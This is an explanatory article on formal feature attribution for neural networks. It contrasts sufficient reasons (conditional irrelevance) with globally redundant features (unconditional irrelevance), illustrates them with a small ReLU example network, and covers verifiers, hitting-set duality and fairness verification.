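# Conditional and unconditional feature attribution: what explanations of neural network predictions can guarantee

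## Predictions, features and completions: a small example network

Feature attribution is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a single prediction of a model in terms of its inputs. Much of the work concerns neural networks, whose formulas are too long for anyone to find the reason for a prediction by reading them. An explanation often divides the input into the pixels, words or table columns that mattered to the prediction and those that did not. "Did not matter" can mean that a part of the input could not have changed the output whatever values the other inputs took (the unconditional reading), or that it could not have changed the output as long as certain other inputs kept their current values (the conditional reading). The unconditional claim is much stronger, and a pixel with an attribution score of zero may satisfy either claim or neither.

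A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a class, such as "spam" or "not spam". Each entry in the list is a feature, such as the brightness of one pixel or the value in one column of a table. In text, the features are usually tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the network first converts into numbers. A region is a set of features. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) ask researchers to state which unit they use, because scores for single pixels and scores for whole patches of an image are not directly comparable.

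Between the list and the class lies arithmetic in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a simple function. A layer therefore computes f(hW + v), where h holds the incoming numbers, W the weights, v the biases, and f is the simple function. Training sets the weights and biases, and they no longer change by the time anyone asks for an explanation. In the networks that Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, analysed, f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, in every layer but the last:

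ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A ReLU leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero. While the sum stays negative, changes to the unit's inputs have no effect on later parts of the network, so a feature can seem to have no influence on the prediction.

The last layer outputs a score, and one more step turns the score into a label. With two classes, that step compares the score with a threshold. With more classes, the network usually computes one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) defines the label this way.

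### The example network

Take four features a, b, c and d, each a number between 0 and 1, and let

score = ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(c − a),

with label 1 if the score is above 1/2 and label 0 otherwise. This is a network with two hidden units. One has weights 1, 1, 0, 0 and bias −1; the other has weights −1, 0, 1, 0 and bias 0; the output adds them up. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, four cases cover everything:

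| a | b | c | ReLU(a + b − 1) | ReLU(c − a) | score | label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a is 1, the difference c − a cannot be positive, so the second unit gives zero and the first gives b. When a is 0, the sum a + b − 1 cannot be positive, so the first unit gives zero and the second gives c. The feature a therefore works as a switch that makes the network return b when a is 1 and c when a is 0, and the network never uses d.

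The input to explain is (1, 1, 0, 0), with score 1 and label 1. The score stays at 1 if c, d or both change to any values between 0 and 1, so c and d look equally irrelevant at this input. But when a is changed to 0, changing c alone changes the label: (0, 1, 0, 0) gets label 0 and (0, 1, 1, 0) gets label 1. Changing d has no effect at any input. Someone who heard that "c and d did not matter" and deleted both columns from the data would break the classifier by removing c, although removing d would be harmless. Can an explanation of this one prediction distinguish c from d, and what would someone have to check before guaranteeing that it is correct?

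### Score and label

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the example network's score is also 0 or 1, so it hardly matters whether a claim concerns the score or the label. The distinction matters for inputs between 0 and 1. At (0.6, 1, 1, 0), the first unit outputs 0.6 and the second outputs 0.4, for a score of 1. Lowering c to 0 reduces the score to 0.6, but the label stays 1 throughout. So with a at 0.6 and b at 1, c is relevant to the score but not to the label. If nothing can change the score, nothing can change the label, but the converse is false.

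In practice, features that guarantee a predicted label can guarantee much less confidence than the model had in the prediction. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, trained boosted trees (models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees) on four public datasets and explained 100 predictions from each class. For each prediction, they found a set of features that guarantees the label when their values are fixed, then computed the lowest confidence the model could reach as the other features varied. On the Spambase data, which has 57 features, the model's mean confidence in its positive predictions was 0.92, but the guaranteed minimum averaged 0.52, just above the threshold for a positive label. In one case from the Adult census data, the model's confidence was 0.98. A set of five features guaranteed the label but a confidence of only 0.51, while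 a different set of six guaranteed 0.89. The size of the gap may well differ for neural networks, but the definitions allow a gap for them too, because a label guarantee only keeps the score on one side of the threshold.

In a classifier with one score per class, a feature that adds the same amount to every score changes all the scores but never the label. A claim that a feature is irrelevant must therefore specify which output it concerns and, if that output is a score, how large a difference counts as a change. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) use a tolerance δ for this in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. They treat two numerical outputs as the same if they differ by at most δ, and two labels as the same only if they are equal.

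### Heat maps and selected sets

Feature-based explanations have two common forms. An attribution method gives every feature an attribution score, meant to express its share in the prediction. For an image, the scores are usually shown as a heat map, with colours laid over the picture. A selection method returns a set of features without ranking them. Létoffé and colleagues describe the selected set as an answer to a "why" question, of the form "if these features take these values, the prediction follows".

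A selected set can therefore be right or wrong, because it comes with an if-then statement that someone can test. A heat map comes with no explicit statement of this kind, so *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) calls it an implicit explanation, which the viewer completes with a sentence such as "the model focused on this part". For the example input, a heat map might give a and b one half each and c and d nothing, and a selection method might return the set {a, b}. Both are fair accounts of the prediction, but neither distinguishes c from d.

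### Completions and the allowed domain

To test an if-then statement about {a, b}, we hold a and b at 1 and fill in the other features in every possible way. Barceló and colleagues write the partly filled input as (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥), where ⊥ marks a blank, and call each way of filling the blanks a completion. With 0/1 values, there are four completions: c and d can be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1. More generally, k blanks with 0/1 values have 2^k completions. The idea is the same when features range over an interval, but there are infinitely many completions. The input being explained is always one of the completions.

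The allowed domain is the set of inputs over which a claim is made, and it limits what "every possible way" covers. For neural networks, *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) lets each feature take any value between its own minimum and maximum. In the example, each of the four features can then take any value in [0,1]. Bassan and colleagues instead allow only inputs within a distance ε of the one being explained.

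The choice of domain can make a false claim true. If each feature of (1, 1, 0, 0) can move by at most 0.2, then a and b are at least 0.8 and c is at most 0.2, so c − a is always negative and the second unit always gives zero. Over this small domain, c never affects the score, whatever the other features do, so it is as irrelevant as d. The label never changes either, since the score is at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. When the features can take any value in [0,1], however, c can decide the label. The claim "c never matters" can therefore be checked only if it specifies a domain.

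### "For all" claims and single inputs

A statement about all completions is a different kind of claim from an observation at one input. Suppose someone runs the network on (1, 1, 0, 0), changes c to 1, runs it again and gets the same score. The two runs show what happens at those two inputs, but not what c does when a is 0. Varying c alone from this input can't show that, because c affects the score only once a has changed too.

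By contrast, one counterexample is enough to refute a "for all" claim. A counterexample is an allowed input that violates the claimed property. For example, the input (0, 1, 0, 0) refutes the claim that b = 1 guarantees label 1, because it has b = 1 and label 0. Refuting the claim that c never affects the label requires two inputs that differ only in c and have different labels, such as (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0).

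Proof is harder because it has to cover every possible input. With sixteen 0/1 inputs one can try every combination, but there are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, or about 10^236. Passing many tests does not show that the untested inputs would pass. Zhang and colleagues recall the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs with a change too small for a person to see that still alters the prediction. Researchers found them in image classifiers that performed very well on ordinary test images, so a counterexample can be almost identical to an input that passed.

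Four tools appear in the debate over what explanations can support, and they differ in how many inputs they take into account:

- A gradient lists, for each feature, how fast the score changes when that feature moves slightly away from its present value; at (1, 1, 0, 0) it is zero for c and for d.
- An attention weight is a number inside a transformer, the design behind most language models, that sets how large a share one token's information has in the mixture a layer computes for another token.
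- A Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average change in the model's value when a feature joins those already present, taken over all orders in which the features could arrive.
- A verifier is a program that proves a property for all inputs in a domain, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

### How a verifier can cover infinitely many inputs

The simplest method replaces numbers with ranges. If a and b are held at 1 while c and d vary from 0 to 1, the first unit's input is exactly 1 and the second's is between −1 and 0, which its ReLU turns into 0. This short calculation shows that the score is 1 for all of the infinitely many completions. Bassan and colleagues apply the same method to a network with two class scores. They hold two of its three inputs fixed, let the third vary over [0,1], and find that the winning class scores between 46 and 55 and the other between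 15 and 22. The label cannot change because these ranges do not overlap.

Ranges can also be too loose to show whether a property holds. If b and c are fixed at 1 while a and d vary, each of the two units outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the calculation puts the score between 0 and 2, on both sides of the threshold. But the true score is a + (1 − a) = 1 for every a. The calculation does not account for both units receiving the same a, so it allows a to be low in one and high in the other. If the range of a is split into thirds, the two lower bounds add up to at least 2/3 within each third, which is above the threshold and proves the property. Each split adds cases, however, and on a large network checking them all can exceed any time limit.

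Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, received nothing for a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers generally did not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to produce its counterexample, and the organisers ran the network on that input to see whether the property failed. A mistaken proof has no such quick test, so it came to light in the competition only if another tool found an input that broke the property.

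## Irrelevant while other inputs stay fixed: sufficient reasons

A verifier needs a property to prove. For an explanation that selects features, that property is usually sufficiency, which means that the selected features, at their present values, settle the label. To define it, let f(x) be the label of input x and S a set of features. For any allowed input z, let (x_S; z_rest) be the completion that takes the features in S from x and all the others from z. Then S is a sufficient reason for the label at x if

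f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every allowed z.

The features outside S form the free set. At (1, 1, 0, 0), the set {a, b} is a sufficient reason for the example network's label, and its free set is {c, d}.

"Every allowed z" covers all combinations of values for the free features, including combinations nobody would think to test, but it keeps the features in S at their values in x. A proof that {a, b} suffices therefore certifies conditional irrelevance, meaning that the region {c, d} cannot change the label while a and b stay at 1. The proof does not cover inputs with a = 0, where c decides the label.

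Guaranteeing a prediction for all possible values of the remaining features can take many more fixed features than guaranteeing it for one set of values. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, studied a simple probabilistic classifier that predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes. One Republican in the data had voted yes seven times. The classifier still labelled him a Republican when three particular yes-votes were kept and all his other votes were set to no. But guaranteeing that label for every combination of his other votes requires fixing at least nine of the sixteen.

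With continuous features, a sufficient reason can cover a very small part of the input space, because it applies only when the features in it keep their exact values. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, gives the example of a small ReLU network with three inputs between 0 and 4. At the input (1, 1, 3), the set {x1, x3} is a sufficient reason. It covers only inputs with x1 = 1, x3 = 3 and any x2. These form a single line segment inside the cube of possible inputs, so the guarantee does not cover an input with x1 = 1.01.

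One remedy is to replace the fixed values with ranges. In the same network, any x1 from 1 to 4 together with any x3 from 3 to 4 also guarantees the label, so the guarantee covers a box instead of a line segment. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) does this for sufficient reasons in general and finds that the minimal reasons stay the same, but each one's guarantee covers more inputs. The guarantee still holds only while the features in the reason stay within their ranges.

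### Minimal reasons and smallest reasons

The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, because fixing every feature leaves only one completion, the input itself. But this set is useless as an explanation. A sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added, so the interesting question is how many features one can remove.

A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if removing any one of its features breaks the guarantee. It is smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. A smallest reason is always subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal reason can have more features than a smallest one.

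Shih and colleagues illustrate the difference with a university admissions classifier that uses four yes/no features: work experience (W), being a first-time applicant (F), passing the entrance exam (E) and good grades (G). It admits anyone whose estimated probability of admission is at least 0.5. An applicant with all four features gets 0.997, and the decision to admit them has three subset-minimal reasons: {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}. {W, G} is the smallest, but removing any feature from either of the other two would also make it insufficient. Researchers mostly use subset-minimal reasons because finding a smallest one takes far more computation. "Minimal" without a qualifier usually means subset-minimal.

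### From prime implicants to neural networks

The idea is older than machine learning. In Boolean logic, an implicant of a function is a set of input values that forces the output to be true. It is a prime implicant if it no longer does so once any of the values is dropped. With 0/1 inputs, the example network has three prime implicants for label 1:

- a = 1 and b = 1
- a = 0 and c = 1
- b = 1 and c = 1

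The last one holds because the network returns either b or c, and both are 1. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) points out that a prime implicant is a property of the whole classifier. An explanation of one prediction is a prime implicant that is also true of the input. Only "a = 1 and b = 1" is true of (1, 1, 0, 0), so {a, b} is its only minimal reason. At (1, 1, 1, 0), "b = 1 and c = 1" is also true, so that input has two minimal reasons, {a, b} and {b, c}.

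In 2018, Shih and colleagues proposed prime implicants as explanations of individual predictions. They translated each classifier into a decision diagram, a graph in which each path tests one feature after another until it reaches "yes" or "no", and computed the prime implicants from it. In the worst case, the size of such a diagram grows exponentially with the number of features.

In the same year, *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) avoided the translation. It writes the model as a set of constraints and uses a solver to check whether those constraints, together with some of the input's feature values, force the label. This works for any model that can be written as constraints the solver can handle, and the paper demonstrates it on ReLU networks. The name "abductive explanation" comes from abduction, which is reasoning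 from an observation back to assumptions that would entail it. Here the observation is the label and the assumptions are feature values.

Terminology varies between papers. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats "abductive explanation" (AXp), "prime implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason" as synonyms. Others, including Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call any set of features that guarantees the label a sufficient reason, and add "minimal" when no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee.

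### Contrastive reasons and hitting sets

Researchers use sufficient reasons to explain why an input gets its label, and contrastive reasons to explain why it doesn't get another. A set of features is a contrastive reason at x if changing only those features can change the label. A minimal contrastive reason is also called a contrastive explanation (CXp). At (1, 1, 0, 0), both {a} and {b} are minimal contrastive reasons, because setting either feature to 0 gives label 0. At (1, 1, 1, 0), {b} is still a minimal contrastive reason, but changing a alone no longer changes the label. The other minimal contrastive reason is {a, c}, because setting both features to 0 changes the label.

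The two kinds of reason determine each other. A set of features S is not sufficient exactly when some change to the features outside S alters the label, which means that some contrastive reason lies entirely outside S. So S is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. A set that shares a member with every set in a collection is called a hitting set of that collection, and it is minimal if no member can be dropped. The minimal sufficient reasons are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive reasons. By the same argument, the minimal contrastive reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient reasons.

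*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves this duality for explanations. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, trace it to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosis, which means working out which parts of a faulty system have failed. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) gives a short example using a classifier with three if-then rules. The example appears below with the cases already discussed.

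| Prediction | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Example network at (1, 1, 0, 0) | {a, b} | {a}, {b} |
| Example network at (1, 1, 1, 0) | {a, b}, {b, c} | {b}, {a, c} |
| Admission of the applicant with all four features | {W, G}, {W, F, E}, {F, E, G} | {W, F}, {W, E}, {W, G}, {F, G}, {E, G} |
| Three-rule decision list | {1, 2}, {3} | {1, 3}, {2, 3} |

In the second row, {a, b} hits {b} because both contain b, and it hits {a, c} because both contain a. The set {a, c} is not a sufficient reason because it shares no element with {b}.

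Bassan, Amir and Katz call a feature necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason, and they prove that a feature is necessary exactly when it forms a contrastive reason by itself. At (1, 1, 1, 0), b is necessary. The admitted applicant has no necessary feature, because losing just one of the four would not have led to rejection, though losing certain pairs would have.

### Free alone and free together

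At (1, 1, 1, 0), the label is 1. If only a changes to 0, the network returns c instead of b, but c is also 1, so the label stays the same. If only c changes to 0, the network still returns b, and the label again stays the same. If both change, the input becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and the score and label fall to 0. So a and c are each irrelevant while all other inputs stay fixed, but they are not jointly irrelevant.

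The admissions classifier behaves the same way. Without work experience, the applicant's probability of admission falls from 0.997 to 0.61, and without good grades it falls to 0.56. The applicant still gets in in both cases. Without either, the probability is 0.006.

The three-input network of Kolárik and colleagues is a more extreme case. Its two hidden units compute ReLU(2·x1 + x3) and ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3), and it chooses class 1 when the first unit's output is at least four times the second's. At (1, 1, 3), the outputs are 5 and 0. If any one input moves anywhere between 0 and 4 while the other two stay fixed, x2 never exceeds x1 + x3, so the second output stays at 0 and the label remains class 1. Yet changing any two inputs together can change the label. For instance, (0, 4, 3) gives outputs of 3 and 1, so the network chooses class 2.

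For images, this means that a region can be relevant even if each of its pixels is irrelevant while the others stay fixed. Suppose a classifier labels a lamp as on when at least one of 100 pixels in a patch is bright, and in the present image all 100 are. Darkening any 99 of them leaves the label unchanged, but darkening all 100 changes it. A method that changes one pixel at a time would find every pixel irrelevant and could easily lead someone to ignore the only part of the image that the classifier uses. To certify that a region is irrelevant, a verifier has to let all its pixels vary at once.

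### Three conditional claims, from weakest to strongest

"This feature does not matter here" can mean at least three things about a single input. The weakest claim is that the feature is free alone, meaning that the label stays the same whatever value the feature takes, as long as all the other features keep their values. A stronger claim is that the feature belongs to a particular free set, such as {c, d}, so the label stays the same under any combination of changes to the features in that set. The strongest is that the feature is locally redundant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal sufficient reason at this input and therefore lies in the free set of every minimal reason.

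The example network separates all three:

| Feature and input | Free alone | In the free set {c, d} | Locally redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| b at (1, 1, 1, 0) | no | no | no |
| a at (1, 1, 1, 0) | yes | no | no |
| c at (1, 1, 1, 0) | yes | yes | no |
| c at (1, 1, 0, 0) | yes | yes | yes |

The middle claim adds information only if it specifies the free set. At (1, 1, 1, 0), a is outside {c, d} but inside {a, d}, the free set that goes with the reason {b, c}. Every feature that is free alone is in the free set of some minimal reason, because all the other features together form a sufficient reason, and dropping as many of them as possible leaves a minimal one. So "some minimal reason leaves this feature out" adds nothing to "this feature is free alone". Naming the free set also specifies which other features can vary at the same time.

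Local redundancy carries over from pixels to regions. No minimal sufficient reason contains a locally redundant feature, so all the locally redundant features lie together in the free set of every such reason. If every pixel in a region is locally redundant, the whole region can vary at once without changing the label, as long as the features in one minimal sufficient reason stay fixed. The same inference fails for pixels that are only individually free, but showing local redundancy requires establishing a fact about every minimal reason rather than just one.

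Even local redundancy applies only to the input being explained. Marques-Silva and Huang call a locally redundant feature irrelevant and "absolutely unimportant for the prediction". Their example is a decision tree with four 0/1 features, which gives label 1 only when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0), the label is 0 and the only minimal reason is {2, 3, 4}, so feature 1 is locally redundant. But if feature 4 is 1 and features 2 and 3 are still 0, feature 1 determines the label. At (1, 0, 0, 0), where the label is again 0, feature 1 is a sufficient reason by itself.

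Their description is right if "unimportant" means that the feature's current value contributes nothing to guaranteeing the label, but it would be wrong as a description of how the tree works. Marques-Silva and Huang also judge Shapley values by this notion of relevance, so how strong their argument against Shapley values is depends on whether this is the right standard.

The example network has the same property. At (1, 1, 0, 0), c is locally redundant. Changing c to 1 doesn't change the label, but at the new input, (1, 1, 1, 0), c belongs to the minimal reason {b, c}. So whether c is redundant depends even on the value of c itself.

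### How many minimal reasons one prediction can have

Bassan, Amir and Katz show that a single prediction can have exponentially many minimal reasons. Their classifier takes n binary features and outputs label 1 when at least half of them (rounded down) are 1. In the input being explained, every feature is 1. Fixing any half of the features guarantees the label, because those features already supply enough 1s. Fixing fewer does not, because all the remaining features could be 0. The minimal reasons are therefore all the sets of exactly half the features (rounded down), and their number grows in proportion to 2^n/√n.

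With 20 features, there are 184,756 minimal reasons, and with 100 there are about 10^29. They are all the same size, so asking for a smallest reason does not narrow the choice. No classifier with the same number of 0/1 features can have more minimal reasons for a prediction. One minimal reason never contains another, and a theorem that Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 limits the number of such sets to exactly these values.

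Actual classifiers can stay far below the limit. For 16 features the limit is 12,870, but the Republican congressman's classification had 30 minimal reasons, two of which contained nine votes each. Thirty is still many more than the single set that a selection method typically returns.

One minimal reason gives a true rule with no superfluous conditions, but it does not show that only the features in it mattered. In the 20-feature example, an explanation would list ten features and omit ten others that play exactly the same part in the prediction. Which ten it lists can depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the order in which an algorithm tries to drop features. At (1, 1, 1, 0), an algorithm that tries to drop a first returns {b, c}, while one that starts with c returns {a, b}.

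Two summaries of the whole collection avoid this arbitrariness. The first lists the necessary features, which occur in every minimal reason. At (1, 1, 1, 0), only b is necessary. The second lists the features that occur in at least one minimal reason, which Marques-Silva and Huang call relevant. Here these are a, b and c, so d is the only locally redundant feature. By duality, the same features occur in the minimal contrastive reasons. Neither summary is guaranteed to be short or informative. In the 20-feature example, no feature is necessary and all 20 are relevant. This accurately describes a classifier that only counts how many features are 1, but it gives no grounds for highlighting any of them.

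## Irrelevant whatever the other inputs hold: unconditional irrelevance

Deleting column c from the data breaks the example network, and deleting column d does not. No sufficient reason for the prediction at (1, 1, 0, 0) shows this difference, because every such reason holds a at 1. The claim that separates c from d holds nothing at its present value. A region R is unconditionally irrelevant to the label if no two allowed inputs that differ only in R have different labels:

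if x and x′ agree on every feature outside R, then f(x) = f(x′).

The region {d} meets this definition because d does not occur in the formula for the score. The region {c} does not, because the inputs (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) differ only in c and get different labels. Replacing the features of an unconditionally irrelevant region with constants from the allowed range leaves the label unchanged for every allowed input. Whether a region is unconditionally irrelevant still depends on the domain. If each feature can move by at most 0.2 from (1, 1, 0, 0), {c} is unconditionally irrelevant as well.

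Bassan and colleagues, in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call a set S of features a global sufficient reason if it is a sufficient reason at every input, so that f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every allowed x and z. A set R is unconditionally irrelevant exactly when its complement S is a global sufficient reason. If R is unconditionally irrelevant, then S suffices at every x, because the completion (x_S; z_rest) can differ from x only in R. Conversely, if S is a global sufficient reason and x and x′ differ only in R, then x′ is a completion of x_S, so both inputs get the same label.

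A global sufficient reason is a set of features without values. A rule such as "a = 1 and b = 1", which Bassan and colleagues call an absolute sufficient reason, also specifies values, and every input that satisfies it gets label 1. The rule needs only two features because it covers only some of the inputs. A set that determines the label at every input has to include c.

### From one input to every input

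At (1, 1, 1, 0), a and c are each free alone, but changing both changes the label. Features that are each free alone at every input are also free together as a region, provided each feature has its own range of values. If a and c were each free alone at every input, changing a would not change the label, and changing c afterwards would not either, because c would be free at the new input too. The actual network does not meet this condition, because c is no longer free once a is 0.

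The same pixel-by-pixel argument works for a region of any size. If each pixel in a region is proved irrelevant across all images, the whole region is unconditionally irrelevant, so a verifier can certify it one pixel at a time. This shortcut is invalid for a claim about a single input. In the lamp classifier, each of the 100 pixels is free alone in the image where all of them are bright, but not in an image where it is the only bright one, so a proof covering all images would fail for every pixel.

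Every feature is therefore either free alone at every input, which makes it unconditionally irrelevant, or necessary at some input, where changing it alone changes the label. Bassan and colleagues prove this and call the unconditionally irrelevant features globally redundant. In the example, a and b are necessary at (1, 1, 0, 0), c is necessary at (0, 1, 1, 0), and d is not necessary at any input.

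A feature that appears in even one minimal reason is not unconditionally irrelevant. If it were, every reason containing it would remain sufficient without it, so none of those reasons would be minimal. The minimal reason {b, c} at (1, 1, 1, 0) therefore shows that c is necessary at some input.

### Why there is only one minimal set

A network has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, although a single prediction can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons. To see why the global one is unique, let S1 and S2 be two global sufficient reasons, and let x and z be any two inputs that agree on the features S1 and S2 share. Let m be the input that takes the features in S1 from x and all the others from z.

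- The input m agrees with x on S1, and S1 is sufficient, so f(m) = f(x).
- It also agrees with z on S2. The features of S2 outside S1 came from z, and the shared features have the same values in x and z. Since S2 is sufficient, f(m) = f(z).

So f(x) = f(z), and the shared features are a global sufficient reason by themselves. There cannot be two different minimal sets, because their overlap would be a smaller set that also suffices. Bassan and colleagues prove this by contradiction and treat networks with a constant label separately. The direct argument also covers those networks, whose unique minimal set is empty.

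For the example network, the unique set is {a, b, c}. An algorithm can find it by starting with all four features and dropping each one if the remaining features are still a global sufficient reason. The order in which it tries the features doesn't affect the result, although it can for a single prediction.

The unique set can be too large to explain why a particular input got its label. For the classifier that outputs 1 when at least half of its 20 features are 1, the set contains all 20. This is correct, and it shows that the classifier can't do without any of them.

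Uniqueness also reveals an error in an example that Bassan and colleagues give for a related theorem. They show that a global sufficient reason must share a feature with every contrastive reason of every input. In their example, the contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and they give {2, 4} as the smallest set that hits them all. But {2, 5} also hits them all, and a classifier cannot have two minimal global sufficient reasons. If changing features 1 and 2 together alters the label, then changing them one after the other must alter it at one of the two steps. So either {1} or {2} is also a contrastive reason at some input, and the list is incomplete. This error does not affect the theorem.

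### When the mixed input is not allowed

The uniqueness proof by Bassan and colleagues requires the mixed input m to belong to the domain, although they write that it makes no assumption about the domain. If each feature can vary independently of the others, m always belongs to the domain, and the theorem applies to both discrete and continuous features, as they claim. The theorem can fail if the domain allows only some combinations of feature values.

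If a domain has two features that are always equal and the label is f = x1, then {1} is a global sufficient reason, because any two allowed inputs that agree on x1 have the same label. So is {2}, because x2 always equals x1. These two minimal sets are disjoint, although the label is not constant. The proof fails because the domain excludes the mixed input m, which would be (0, 1) for x = (0, 0) and z = (1, 1). The division of features into two classes also fails. Neither feature is necessary at any input, since neither can change alone, and each is unconditionally irrelevant by itself, although together they determine the label.

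This situation occurs in ordinary tabular data. Developers often use one-hot encoding, which turns a column with k categories into k separate 0/1 features, exactly one of which is 1. A column for sex with two categories becomes two features, "female" and "male", and no two valid inputs differ in only one of them. Each feature on its own is therefore unconditionally irrelevant over valid inputs, even if the network's prediction depends only on sex. The definition gives the right answer only when R contains both features. Features in realistic domains also depend on each other in many less obvious ways.

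A tolerance on the score also breaks uniqueness. For networks with numerical outputs, Bassan and colleagues suggest calling a set sufficient if the output moves by at most δ, and they note that the global definitions can be adapted in the same way. The uniqueness proof then fails, because the mixed input's output is within δ of the outputs for both x and z, which may therefore lie up to 2δ apart. Let score = 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2 with both features between 0 and 1, and let δ be 0.1. Then {1} and {2} are each sufficient, because the feature left out moves the score by at most 0.1. The empty set is not sufficient, because the two features together can move the score by 0.2. Certifying a region one pixel at a time fails here too, since 784 pixels that each move a score by at most 0.001 can together move it by 0.784.

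### Proof from the wiring

The easiest proof of unconditional irrelevance uses the network's structure. If no path of non-zero weights leads from a region to the output, nothing in the region can affect the output. In the example network, both weights on d are 0, which is enough to prove that d is irrelevant. The proof holds for the score as well as the label, and for any values of the inputs, so it doesn't depend on the domain.

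Convolutional networks, which process images patch by patch, give many such proofs for their internal units. If each first-layer unit reads 3 by 3 pixels and the filters move one pixel at a time, a second-layer unit that reads a 3 by 3 patch of the first layer depends on 5 by 5 pixels, called its receptive field. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the other 759 are unconditionally irrelevant to that unit, whatever weights training produced. The same proof usually fails for the label, because later layers combine patches from the whole image until every pixel has a path to the output. Attention masks in transformers can cut paths in a similar way.

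With tabular data, a developer can make a column irrelevant to the network's output by leaving it out of the input. Dependency fairness, which requires that inputs differing only in a sensitive attribute get the same label, is therefore trivial to satisfy. Boetius and Leue (2023) make this point in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* and consider the criterion overly simplistic for that reason.

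A missing path is sufficient for unconditional irrelevance but not necessary. Add the term

ReLU(d) − ReLU(d + 1) + 1

to the example network's score. For d between 0 and 1, the term is d − (d + 1) + 1 = 0, so the score is the same as before and d is still unconditionally irrelevant. But the network now has two paths from d to the output, and they cancel. The cancellation depends on the domain. At d = −1, the term is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, which raises the score at (1, 0, 0, d) from 0 to 1 and changes the label. A proof for the interval from 0 to 1 would mislead anyone who later fed the network negative values of d.

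Training rarely sets weights to exactly zero, so in a fully connected network every column normally has a path to the output. Proving that a column is irrelevant then requires reasoning about the values the network computes.

### Proof from two copies of the network

An ordinary verifier checks a property of one input at a time, such as "the score is above 1/2". Unconditional irrelevance concerns pairs of inputs, and computer scientists call such a property a hyperproperty.

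A verifier can check unconditional irrelevance as an ordinary property of a larger network that runs the original twice. For feature d, the larger network has five inputs, a, b, c, d and d′. One copy of the original receives (a, b, c, d), the other receives (a, b, c, d′), and a final step compares their labels. If the verifier proves that the labels are equal for all values of the five inputs, d is unconditionally irrelevant. If it finds a counterexample, anyone can run the original network on the two inputs to confirm that the labels differ. For c, the same construction could return the counterexample a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, c′ = 1 and d = 0.

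Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, build such a product network by placing each layer's weights twice along the diagonal of a larger matrix, with zeros elsewhere, so that the copies do not interact. The last step computes |h(x) − h(x′)|, where h is the 0/1 label. Existing verifiers can process this absolute value because it is the sum of two ReLUs, |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). Boetius and Leue generalise the idea by adding a small hand-built network in front to generate the inputs for comparison and another behind to check the outputs. They prove that the combined network satisfies an ordinary property exactly when the original satisfies the hyperproperty. For an attribute with A categories, the front network produces A versions of the same person, one per category, and the back network checks that all of them get the same class. Boetius and Leue did not test the method experimentally.

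Keeping the two copies consistent is difficult. Many verifiers, including the one that Khedr and Shoukry use, replace each ReLU with a triangle of permitted outputs. When c − a can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the triangle at c − a = 0 permits any output from 0 to 1/2, although the true output is 0. The relaxed version of one copy can then output 1/2 while the other outputs 0 for the same a and c, a difference that the real network can't produce. Splitting the problem into the cases c ≥ a and c ≤ a removes the error, since the ReLU is a straight line in each. But the product network has twice as many ReLUs to split as the original. Boetius and Leue note that verifiers in 2017 could not prove global robustness, which also concerns pairs of inputs, though later methods have succeeded.

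### Proving that a protected attribute never changes a decision

Most of the practical examples come from fairness research, which uses the same definition. Bassan and colleagues note that a classifier is free of bias, in the sense used there, exactly when all its protected features are globally redundant.

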